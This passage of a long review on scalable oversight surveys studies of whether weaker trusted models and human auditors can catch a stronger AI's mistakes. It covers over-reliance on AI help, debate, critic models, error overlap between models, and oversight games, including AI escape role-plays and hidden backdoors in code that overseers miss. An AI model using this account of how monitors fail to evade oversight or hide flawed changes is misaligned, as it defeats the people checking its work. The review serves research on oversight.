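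| Committee accuracy | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Subtask delegation (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions the model got right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |
| Questions the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the models' errors. With candidate answers, even someone who always picked the better of the committee's and Sonnet's answers would have reached only about 72% accuracy, down from 78% without them. Some of the lost corrections may have been lucky guesses that people stopped making once they had some basis for an answer. The pattern doesn't depend on the largest dataset, though. When Shi and colleagues gave every dataset equal weight, individual raters' accuracy on the model's errors fell by 12.6 points with candidate answers and 10.8 with subtask delegation.

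When the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong, raters who chose from a list of candidate answers seldom picked a better one. On questions about deceptive messages where a lower-ranked candidate was right, they picked it 11% of the time. The ranking was hidden from raters, but the wording of Sonnet's reasons may have revealed which answer it ranked first. In one conversation, an assistant gave an answer that assumed the user was male and then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters recognised this as deceptive. Sonnet's reason for "not deceptive" was a flat statement that the assistant was being truthful, while its reason for "deceptive" began with "one could argue". Two of the three raters with help chose "not deceptive".

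Subtask delegation was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but Gemini often left none. On the questions about cultures, it filled in 96% of the subtasks and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so raters were mostly reviewing a finished answer in pieces. On one question about which of two replies a user would prefer, the subtasks were to judge which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall. Gemini chose the same reply for both, and all three raters agreed with it. Three people working alone had all chosen the other reply, which the user preferred, and had spent less time on the question.

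Help could mislead people even when the model's own answer was correct. For one question, raters had to name a Danish film director whose birth year was a given number of years after those of two other people. Gemini answered correctly, but the subtasks did not show its answer. Each rater relied on a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and they chose three different wrong directors.

### Unsafe plans, and the limits of the comparison

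The robot plans are most like flagged actions, since the rater has to accept or refuse each one. On detailed plans that were unsafe, unaided committees were right 89.7% of the time. This fell to 84.9% with subtask delegation and to 81.2% with candidate answers, which nearly doubled the share of unsafe plans that were accepted. Accuracy on safe plans rose, so the help seems to have made people readier to accept plans in general. In an audit, this would mean catching fewer unsafe actions and wrongly rejecting fewer safe ones.

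However, only 11 people rated the robot plans without help, compared with 21 who saw candidate answers and 43 who used subtask delegation. A few unusually careful people in the unaided group could account for much of the difference. Shi and colleagues collected the three sets of ratings in separate rounds and have no record of assigning people at random, so they describe the results as comparisons between groups, which do not establish that the help caused the change. They also tested each kind of help with only one model, so differences between Sonnet and Gemini could explain a difference between the methods.

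Shi and colleagues let the models search the web when measuring the models' own accuracy on factual and cultural questions, but not when the same models helped raters. These questions come from two of the datasets and make up nearly two fifths of the total. The largest loss in the study, a fall of 26.3 points on one set of factual questions with candidate answers, may therefore mostly reflect the assistant's lack of web search. By contrast, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when to treat groups of people differently.

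The raters were also members of the public with some experience of AI tasks. A software engineer auditing the pipeline change would have more knowledge to check the model's verdict against and might keep more corrections, but Shi and colleagues did not test this.

### Choosing whom to believe

When the committee and the model disagree, a developer must decide which verdict to follow. Shi and colleagues tried to automate that choice. One rule followed whichever side was more confident. Another used the committee's verdict only when the model's confidence fell below a threshold. A third used both sides' confidence to predict which would be right. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–model pairing. Even with the rule that turned out best for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points worse than using only the better side.

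Some rules did slightly better on the test questions overall. The best one for Sonnet and unaided committees reached 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for a perfect chooser. The rules failed mainly because models were often confident about errors that people could have corrected. In 39 cases with unsafe robot plans, all five of Sonnet's sampled answers were wrong and the committee was right, but the rule that compared confidence broke the tie in Sonnet's favour.

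An audit could use a more cautious rule, such as blocking whatever either the human committee or the model rejects. On the more explicit robot tasks, adding the committee's refusals to Sonnet's would have caught 48 more unsafe tasks but wrongly rejected 15 more safe ones. With Gemini, it would have caught only 20 more unsafe tasks and wrongly rejected 14 more safe ones. Unsafe actions are probably much rarer in ordinary work than in a test set, so the extra false rejections could easily outnumber the extra catches in ordinary work.

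The model's confidence was more useful in fact-checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind that searched the web and judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and measured its confidence by how much the runs agreed. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of the runs agreed, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

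Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would on new sentences. However, a range of cut-offs beat the fact-checker alone. The rule worked because the fact-checker's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. A developer would have to check that this is also true of its trusted model's verdicts on code, by testing the model on changes whose correct verdicts the developer already knows.

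### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested which parts of the fact-checker's work would help people with the sentences that were hard for it. Nine groups each saw a different selection from its search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and a tenth group worked without its help. Each person was in only one group.

People who worked alone were right 67.3% of the time on the 280 sentences. Those who saw only the search results and the quotations the fact-checker had selected were right 73.3% of the time. When the fact-checker's own verdict was correct, these quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, the quotations did no measurable harm, as people who saw them were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people working alone.

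When the fact-checker was right, adding its reasoning and verdicts raised people's accuracy to 84–86%. When it was wrong, the odds of a correct human verdict fell to about half their level without help. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so average accuracy alone would have shown no significant effect. Jain and colleagues had warned participants in several places that the material could be misleading, but the warnings did not prevent over-reliance, and neither did a bonus for accuracy in a follow-up test.

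The harm from showing verdicts is better established than the benefit of quotations. The gain from 67.3% to 73.3% had a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group. If all nine kinds of help were useless and the comparisons were independent, at least one result that strong would appear about one time in five. Overall accuracy was 91.3% when the fact-checker was combined with quotation-assisted raters and 89.3% when it was combined with unaided raters. Many of the assisted raters had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

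With practice, people working alone went from being right on 75.1% of the full set of sentences at the start to 82.7% in a later round. By then, the quotations no longer helped people significantly, and a display with the fact-checker's verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. Help that suits new auditors may hold back experienced ones, because they have more knowledge of their own that it could override.

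For the pipeline change, evidence without a verdict might be a list of the 400 records missing from the new exclusion list, produced by a program that compares the two files. The auditor would see the records before hearing whether the trusted model thinks the change is safe. The quotations in Jain and colleagues' experiment were also checked by software, which confirmed that each appeared word for word on the web page. Most people can understand a quotation about how much vitamin C strawberries contain, but an auditor who does not know why the old list existed could look at all 400 records and see nothing wrong. The auditor might then need the trusted model's reasoning, which encourages over-reliance.

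### Lists of suspected faults

A list of suspected faults is more informative to the auditor than raw evidence, but the auditor must still decide the overall verdict. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested this kind of help on code. They used people's ratings of critiques to train a model called CriticGPT to quote passages from a program and comment on what was wrong with them.

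To get programs with known faults, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to explain each one. The contractors also tested the bugs on an existing AI critic, and each bug was supposed to get past it at least once in three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the programs without help. They could run the code and took a median of 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

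The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques included more of the real problems but also more invented ones, and McAleese and colleagues developed a search method that let them choose the balance between the two. At their standard setting, the critic commented on about four passages per program. An auditor with ten minutes who checked every comment would have about two and a half minutes for each and no time to look for anything else.

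When reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments, they often kept or deleted them and less often added their own. These human-AI teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. The reviewers therefore removed false alarms but did little about the bugs CriticGPT had missed, which are the more dangerous errors in an audit. Jain and colleagues likewise describe the study as one in which people with an AI critic did not outperform the critic.

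All the programs in these tests contained a known bug, and the reviewers wrote critiques instead of approving or rejecting the code. The study therefore cannot show how often an invented bug would lead an auditor to reject a sound program. The gap between people and critics has probably also changed since 2024, because far more capable models now write both the code and the critiques.

### Arguments for both sides

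In a debate, the judge hears the case for and against each answer, which should make a wrong verdict easier to avoid. The early experiments with human judges mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges had not read. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. Michael and colleagues (2023) compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) varied the strength of the AI models that gave the advice and found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

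Jain and colleagues interpret these experiments as showing that debate helps when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, and that further rounds of argument add nothing. An auditor who has no time to read 3,000 lines is in much the same position as a judge who has not read the story. The story experiments are weaker evidence about an auditor who has read the important lines but lacks the expertise to understand them.

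An adviser that is wrong half the time is also unlike a trusted model, which an auditor would expect to be right. Recchia and colleagues therefore told participants, truthfully, that their model was right most of the time but not always. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed, talked to an older OpenAI model for as long as they wished, and then answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. The model's own answer, recorded beforehand, was right for three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

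The conversation raised participants' accuracy from 55% on their first guesses to 71% on their final answers, but they would have reached 75% by copying the model's recorded answers. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments (Vaccaro et al., 2024) that found a similar pattern. On average, people working with AI did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, especially where the AI was more accurate than the people.

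Reading arguments for both sides made people less willing to follow the model. People who read them answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 69% for people who did not, but the planned tests found no significant benefit. On the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. They point to a similar result from Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used weak AI models as judges. Arguments for both sides helped those judges when the overseen model was wrong but lowered their accuracy when it was right.

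Jain and colleagues included a short debate among their nine kinds of help, showing people one complete fact-check that argued the sentence was accurate and another that argued it was not. The debate caused no detectable over-reliance, but accuracy was 64.9%, no better than the 67.3% that people reached alone. People may have ignored the debate because its display was twice as long as any other. Seeing both sides thus seems to preserve people's ability to correct the model's mistakes without reliably making them more accurate overall, at least in these short formats, which are about as much as an auditor could read in ten minutes.

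Recchia and colleagues also looked at how people reached the right answer when the model's recorded answer was wrong. People did so in 72 of 192 such cases. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40, participants had noticed contradictions in its replies, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. The remaining 12 were mostly slips or lucky guesses. So participants had clearly worked for the correction in only about one in five of the model's errors. Most of those corrections depended on inconsistencies that a more capable model might not produce.

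### Judging before the help arrives

Asking people to commit to a verdict before they see the model's might also protect corrections. Shi et al. and Jain et al. both cite earlier research in which this kind of step reduced over-reliance. Shi et al. recommend testing it for AI oversight but did not test it themselves.

Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that recording a first guess before talking to the model is not enough to stop people from moving towards its answer when it is wrong. On average, the odds participants gave to the model's answer roughly doubled when it was wrong and increased by a factor of four and a half when it was right. Most participants had little knowledge to rely on, since their first guesses were only slightly better than chance. All of them made a first guess, so the experiment can't show whether people would have deferred even more without one.

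In a second experiment, people had more time and could use the web. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar topics. For each question, participants recorded a first estimate, read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched it for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer. Experts had confirmed that, wherever GPT-4 was wrong, at least one suggestion on the list could lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

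The group without the list was right 74% of the time and the group with it 73%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Neither group did better than people who had accepted every answer. Research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Jain and colleagues' participants had benefited from seeing evidence without a verdict, but Recchia and colleagues' participants already knew the verdict when they began searching and may have looked for support for it. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the difficulty of the questions and who selected the evidence, so seeing the verdict first may not fully explain the different results.

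For the pipeline change, an early verdict would be useful even if the auditor later abandoned it. The developer could keep both verdicts on record and send the change to a specialist whenever the early one disagreed with the trusted model's. In Shi and colleagues' data, the unaided committee and Sonnet disagreed on 28% of the questions, with one right and the other wrong. Settling that many disagreements would take a lot of specialist time.

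### Confidence and accuracy after help

A developer can't tell from auditors' confidence whether the help is working. Shi and colleagues found that people using subtask delegation reported more confidence than unaided raters, so their answers were chosen more often when answers were combined by confidence, but the combined answers were no more accurate. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's wrong answers also became more confident in them, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new display raised confidence more than accuracy.

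Extra time spent on a verdict is also a poor guide to its accuracy. In Shi and colleagues' study, some kinds of help made people take much longer to answer without making their answers more accurate. An auditor who takes the full ten minutes and feels sure of the verdict may have spent most of that time reading the trusted model's case for it.

The developer would have to test auditors on actions with known verdicts, with and without help, and compare the share of the trusted model's errors that each group corrects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share from 37% to 21%, about the size of the fall Shi and colleagues found with candidate answers, each group would need to judge around 120 actions the model had misjudged. If the model is wrong one time in ten, that means about 1,200 actions per group. The developer could use fewer actions by including a higher proportion that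 the model misjudged, but auditors who found its advice wrong half the time would soon stop trusting it, and the test would no longer show how they behave when it is usually right.

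## How much weaker than the audited model can the assistant be?

The trusted model has to be weak enough for the developer to trust it, but capable enough to spot problems in the pipeline change. It may stay in use through several releases of the audited model, so the capability gap between them tends to grow. If reviews got worse at a known rate as the gap widened, the developer could set a maximum gap and find a new trusted model whenever a release exceeded it. This would require a way to measure the gap and evidence that the measurement predicts how well the weaker model reviews.

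### Measuring the gap

Size, usually measured by the number of weights, is the easiest thing to compare. But companies often keep that number secret, and models of very different sizes can be equally good. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) lists ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion weights, was rated level with Alibaba's Qwen 2, with 72 billion.

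Benchmark scores can measure the gap between the two models on the kind of work under review, which is the gap that matters in an audit. However, a ten-point gap reflects a larger relative difference in mistakes when scores are high. A model that scores 60% makes four fifths as many mistakes as one that scores 50%, but a model that scores 99% makes about a tenth as many as one that scores 89%. When both models score close to 100%, the benchmark no longer shows which is better.

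Elo ratings, which chess players use, are calculated from the results of contests. If one side's rating is D points higher than the other's, the weaker side's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. The weaker side's expected score is about 36% for a gap of 100 points, 24% for 200, 9% for 400 and 1% for 800. At 400 points, the stronger side's expected score is ten times the weaker side's. Only the difference between two ratings matters, and the 400 in the formula is a convention from chess.

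On Chatbot Arena, a gap of 400 points means that people would choose the weaker model's answer about 9% of the time. We can't infer from this how often the weaker model would catch the stronger one's bad actions, because the site doesn't test whether one model can find a flaw that another has tried to hide. A rating for oversight has to come from contests between models that do test this.

### Oversight as a contest

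Engels and colleagues ran such contests with 14 language models in early 2025. They wanted a failure rate for oversight that people could compare with the numerical limits US regulators apply to aircraft and nuclear reactors. In each game, one model played the overseer and another tried to defeat the oversight. They used the win rates from all the pairings to calculate two ratings for each model, one for each role. They then compared these with the model's Arena rating, which they used as a measure of general ability.

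Engels and colleagues expected skill at a game to be a piecewise-linear function of general ability, with two plateaus. Below some level g1, a model cannot really play, so a little more ability makes no difference. Above a higher level g2, more ability no longer helps, just as two perfect players always draw at noughts and crosses. Between g1 and g2, the game rating rises by α points for every point of general ability. If α is 2, a model that gains 100 points on the Arena gains 200 at the game. The researchers first tried this on a simple counting game, for which the models wrote programs, and the ratings followed the expected shape apart from some deviations among the weaker models. For the oversight games, they used a statistical criterion to decide which plateaus the data supported.

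| Game | What the overseer has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Oversight success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two models is defending the right answer | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out with other players which of them is secretly an opponent | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains hidden behaviour | Overseers barely improve, the other side improves quickly | 10.0% |
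| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play that another model narrates | Overseers improve, the other side barely does | 9.4% |

The success rates are estimates for a chain of overseers. The trusted model oversees a slightly stronger model, and if that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next one. Every step must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Engels and colleagues tried chains of one to 20 steps and reported the highest success rate.

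In a simple case, a chain of oversight steps improves the chance of success only if the rules favour the overseer when the two models are equally able. Suppose first that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role, and that two equally able models have even chances. Across a gap of 400 points, a single overseer succeeds 9.1% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each and 5.8% of the time together, and four steps of 100 points succeed together only 1.7% of the time. Now suppose the rules give the overseer a head start worth 400 points. Across the same gap, a single overseer succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps succeed 76% of the time each and 58% together, while three steps lower the total to 56%. The gain is larger across a gap of 800 points, where a single overseer with the same head start succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of four steps succeeds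 33% of the time.

The chain would also need each step to make the stronger model safe to rely on, and none of the four games tested that. When an overseer wins a round of Mafia, the losing model is no more trustworthy than before, so the developer has no reason to let it oversee the next model.

### Why the games differ, and what they omit

Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest figure, but a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%. If a judge were right 51.7% of the time whichever answer was true, a verdict would multiply the odds in favor of the chosen answer by only 1.07, which is almost no information. The debate result therefore isn't evidence that oversight works across a gap of 400 points.

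Making the escaping model stronger hardly helped it in Wargames, while stronger overseers did stop it more often. Overseers still succeeded least often in this game, which suggests that its rules favour the escaping side. Engels and colleagues made the narrator stricter and limited the number of actions, and the pattern stayed much the same. A role-played escape also depends on what the narrator judges plausible, so the result may have little to do with whether a model could carry out such a plan.

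Backdoor Code is the nearest of the four to an audit of the pipeline change, and more capable overseers did almost no better at it. Stronger models on the other side did much better, but only because they more often produced a hidden change that worked. Overseers were no more likely to miss a working change when a stronger model had written it. The programs were short answers to programming problems, and Engels and colleagues say the changes were often obvious to people. The rules also had no penalty for rejecting sound code, so an overseer that flagged every program would have won every round.

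The 400-point gap is larger than any that Engels and colleagues tested. The strongest model in their study had an Arena rating of 1377 and the weakest 1103, a difference of 274. They extended their fitted lines beyond that range and assumed that the lines would not plateau. In the actual rounds of Backdoor Code, even the strongest model did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest overseers, so the 10.0% depends heavily on the extended lines.

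Engels and colleagues acknowledge that Arena ratings partly reflect which answers people like. They also told the models to act deceptively, and a model that deceives without being told to might behave differently. No people took part in the games. In an audit, the trusted model only has to help someone else reach a verdict, which may be easier or harder than winning a contest alone.

### Judges too weak to use the help

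Earlier work had varied the strength of the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used four language models as judges, in place of people, on nine sets of questions with two possible answers. In the main tests, the debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was also the strongest judge. The weakest judge was the 7-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma.

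In some of the tasks, only the debaters could read the article that contained the answer. On those tasks, every judge except Gemma was more accurate after a debate than when it answered with neither the debate nor the article. Every judge was even more accurate when given the article, so even a weak model made better use of the evidence than of two stronger models' arguments about it.

In other tasks, such as mathematics and logic, the judge had the same information as the debaters and lacked only their ability. Debate then helped much less:

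- Gemma was less accurate after a debate than when it answered alone.
- OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was somewhat more accurate (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro, which judged about as well as GPT-3.5, showed no significant change.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, was less accurate.

This looks like a lower limit, below which a model cannot follow an argument well enough to benefit from it. There also seems to be an upper limit, where a judge as good as the debaters has nothing to learn from them. Between these limits, the benefit was small and significant for only one of the two judges. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers train models to answer questions directly and rarely to judge debates, so extra training in judging might have helped.

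Judging ability roughly followed general ability in this study, but a more capable judge could often have answered the questions without help. An auditor's assistant usually has the different task of noticing a fault that nobody has described.

### Monitors that did not know what to look for

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) studies a simple problem of that kind. An AI service works for several customers at once, and a bug can make it answer one customer with another's private data. A monitor model reads a single session and approves or blocks it. Xu measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of leaks the monitor blocks and the share of clean sessions it approves, so guessing scores 50%.

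Some leaks are impossible to detect from one session. If the service tells a customer that their delivery address is 12 Hill Road, nothing in the sentence shows whose address it is. Xu proves that no monitor can have a balanced accuracy above ½ + ½ × TV, where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in probability that any test could find between leaking and clean sessions. If the sessions look exactly alike, TV is 0 and even the most capable monitor can score no higher than 50%. Similarly, in the pipeline change, a reviewer who sees only the code that loads the exclusion list, and never the list itself, cannot tell which entries are missing, however capable the reviewer is.

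Xu could set TV exactly by choosing what leaked. Each of 40 kinds of personal data had four interchangeable values, and at TV = 0 the program drew both the customer's own value and the other customer's value from the same four. At TV = 1, every leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood group where the address should be, and a 20-line program with a list of the allowed values scored 100%.

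Nine language models, from the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, scored about 50% at TV = 0, as they had to. At TV = 1, they averaged only 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. The rank correlation between a model's general ability and its shortfall was 0.15. With nine models, the correlation would have to be about 0.7 to rule out chance, so ability might still have had a moderate effect.

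Xu made a much larger difference by adding one sentence that told seven of the models to check whether the stated value was the right kind for the field. Their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8% at TV = 1 but stayed at chance at TV = 0. So most of the shortfall came from not being told what to check. The wording of the original task may also explain part of it, because the models had to decide whether a session was "safe to release", and a blood group in place of an address could reasonably look like a harmless mistake.

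Xu then varied the evidence as well as the instructions. The monitor could see a second run of the same request, with another customer's data changed. If the answer changed too, it must have depended on that data.

| What the monitor had | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 50.5% | 50.4% (asked to imagine a second run) |
| Two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
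| The customer's true value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

The monitors needed both the evidence and an instruction to compare it. Asking them to imagine the second run did not help, because what they imagined matched the real run only 1.2% of the time. They usually repeated the value they had already seen.

The sessions in the main tests were artificial and only two lines long, and the models had room for little more than a one-word verdict, so they could not reason step by step. Results also varied when Xu changed the problem. In a test of whether a model's verdicts just followed the opinion of the person asking, monitors with two runs and a rule averaged 83.9%, but individual models scored from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o did worse with the rule (89%) than without it (99%). On long sessions, two of seven models lost up to 39 points, while the other five held steady or improved. A trusted model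 that does well on one check may therefore fail on a similar one, and the developer can't use the model's general ability to predict which checks it will fail.

In another example, two leading models reviewed the first version of Xu's own benchmark and certified all 40 kinds of data as sound. A simple count then showed that the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could have beaten chance by flagging large values. The models had judged each pair plausible but missed the pattern across the set. Fixing this flaw overturned three of Xu's findings.

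### Strong reviewers of code

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by two Amazon researchers (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), tested newer models on work much closer to the pipeline change. It used 280 chains of 20 programming requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source projects. Ten coding agents worked through the chains, starting each request from the code they had left after the previous one. On average, they completed 51% of the chains. Hidden tests written by the projects' developers showed whether the agents had carried out each request correctly, but the agents never saw the results.

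Cuadron and Gupta also asked whether the same ten models could catch one another's mistakes. They took 109 wrong versions of a request from each author model and paired each with a correct version of the same request by the same model. A wrong version had failed its own hidden tests or broken something that worked before. Each reviewer judged all 2,180 versions without knowing which model had written them. It could write and run tests, and had up to 90 minutes per review, nine times as long as the auditor had.

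The table includes Youden's J, which is the share of wrong versions rejected plus the share of correct versions accepted, minus 1. If every review ends in a decision, J equals the catch rate minus the false rejection rate. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and a reviewer that guesses or rejects everything scores 0.

| Model | Chains completed as author | Wrong versions accepted as reviewer | Correct versions rejected as reviewer | J |
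|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
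| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |

None of the models separated wrong code from correct code well. The GPT models rejected much of both, and the others accepted nearly everything. If 10% of changes are bad, an approval from Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, lowers the chance that a change is bad to about 8.5%. A rejection is more informative and multiplies the odds that the change is bad by about three, but the model rejects fewer than one in four wrong versions.

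The two best authors were also the two best reviewers, so ability may matter. Among the other eight models, the two rankings differ. GPT-6 Astra, the third-best author, was close to useless as a reviewer, and slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8, the weakest author. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between chains completed and J is about 0.4. With so few models, it would have to be about 0.65 to rule out chance.

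Claude Opus 5.5 was better at writing this code than the other nine models, yet as a reviewer it accepted 75% of their wrong versions. So the developer can't make this kind of review reliable just by choosing a trusted model that is nearly as capable as the audited one.

The test was harder than an average code review in some respects. Whoever wrote the wrong versions believed they were finished when submitting them, so the obvious mistakes were probably already gone. A language model wrote the specifications from the hidden tests, and three other models checked them, but no person has yet. A reviewer might therefore have accepted code that met the specification but failed a test for a detail the specification didn't mention. The results also cover only Python projects, many of them small, and only honest mistakes, and a deliberate flaw could be harder to find.

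Running tests did not solve the problem. Between 94% and 98% of the reviews included tests that exercised the code, but the error rates were almost the same when Cuadron and Gupta counted only those reviews. In a separate experiment with four models, the human developers' correct code passed the tests that a model wrote from the specification only 30% to 56% of the time. By contrast, a single outside message that a request had failed, followed by one attempt at repair, raised chain completion from 51% to 59%. That message came from the hidden tests, which developers don't have for new work.

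These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. Kenton and colleagues compared judges on questions with two given answers, one of them right, where more knowledge helps directly. In the tests by Xu and by Cuadron and Gupta, the reviewer had to discover what might be wrong. Overseers in Backdoor Code had a similar task, and greater ability barely helped them either. Cuadron and Gupta also compared only recent, strong models, so they could easily have missed a difference between very weak and strong reviewers. A reviewer probably needs some minimum of general ability to be useful, and ability seems to matter more when someone has already narrowed the question.

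### The cost of too small a gap

A trusted model close to the audited one may also make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' errors overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. Both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity score is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this calculation to account for whether two models choose the same wrong answer and the probability each model gave each option.

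Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on multiple-choice questions, comparing models of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped. The overlap was only slightly greater on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others, without giving the judges an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after adjustment for those models' actual accuracy. One judge, the 72-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

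The GPT reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's study were similarly more likely to accept wrong code if they had written it themselves. Each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong versions, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. The reviewers were not told who had written the code, so whatever caused a model's mistakes may also have caused it to miss them in review.

A stronger reviewer can lose its advantage if it shares the audited model's errors. Suppose the audited model makes honest mistakes in ten changes. A weak reviewer whose errors are unrelated to the model's misses 40% of the mistakes, so it lets four through on average. A strong reviewer normally misses only 10%, but it shares the misunderstanding behind five of the ten. It misses all five of those and 10% of the other five, so it lets 5.5 through on average. The weak reviewer might also reject more sound changes, so a developer would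 have to compare both error rates.

A weaker model can even answer some questions correctly that a stronger one gets wrong. On 15 tasks, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller models already trained on the task. The larger models improved more on tasks where their errors differed more from the smaller models' errors. That result concerns training, and all of this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that choosing a dissimilar reviewer would improve an audit. Errors on multiple-choice questions may also overlap more or less than errors in reviewing code. Still, the findings are a reason to compare the two models' mistakes before deciding that the more capable one is the better assistant.

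### Setting a limit

How much weaker the trusted model can be depends on what it has to do. None of these studies supports a single maximum gap, whether measured in weights, benchmark points or Elo.

The widest gaps in ability look acceptable when the developer can say exactly what to compare and supply both items. Models of very different ability did well in Xu's tests under those conditions. For the pipeline change, a weak trusted model could probably check whether every entry in the old exclusion list is also in the new one, though a short program could do it better. The author's ability makes little difference to that comparison, provided the author can't alter the lists. The developer would still have to test the chosen model on the specific check, since some of Xu's monitors failed where others were perfect.

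When the trusted model has to weigh arguments about facts it cannot look up, it needs some minimum competence. Kenton and colleagues' weakest judge was below that minimum and the others were above it. The study covered only four judges and no debater stronger than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is too narrow a range to show how much weaker than the audited model the trusted model can be.

The evidence does not support relying on an assistant to answer an open question such as "Is this change safe?", even if the assistant is as capable as the audited model. Claude Opus 5.5 was more capable than the models it reviewed and still approved most of their mistakes. A developer might do better to turn the open question into specific comparisons, although someone has to know which comparisons matter.

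No one has established how to convert ratings from a game into results in an audit. To do so, researchers would pair several trusted models with several audited models at different rating gaps, and collect bad and sound changes from each audited model. They would measure how often auditors catch the bad changes and wrongly reject the sound ones with each trusted model's help, then test whether the gap predicts those rates for new pairs. Engels and colleagues call for trials in more realistic settings but did not run this test, and neither their study nor the others had human auditors. Until someone runs it, we cannot reliably tell from a gap of 400 points whether the auditor will catch the missing test questions.

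In the meantime, a developer can measure the trusted model's error rates directly and set limits on them. The developer would have to repeat the measurement for each new audited model, using changes that model wrote, because a new model may make different mistakes, not just fewer. Changes with known verdicts also become harder to obtain as the audited model gets further ahead of the people who could judge them.

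## What can be checked without understanding the action?

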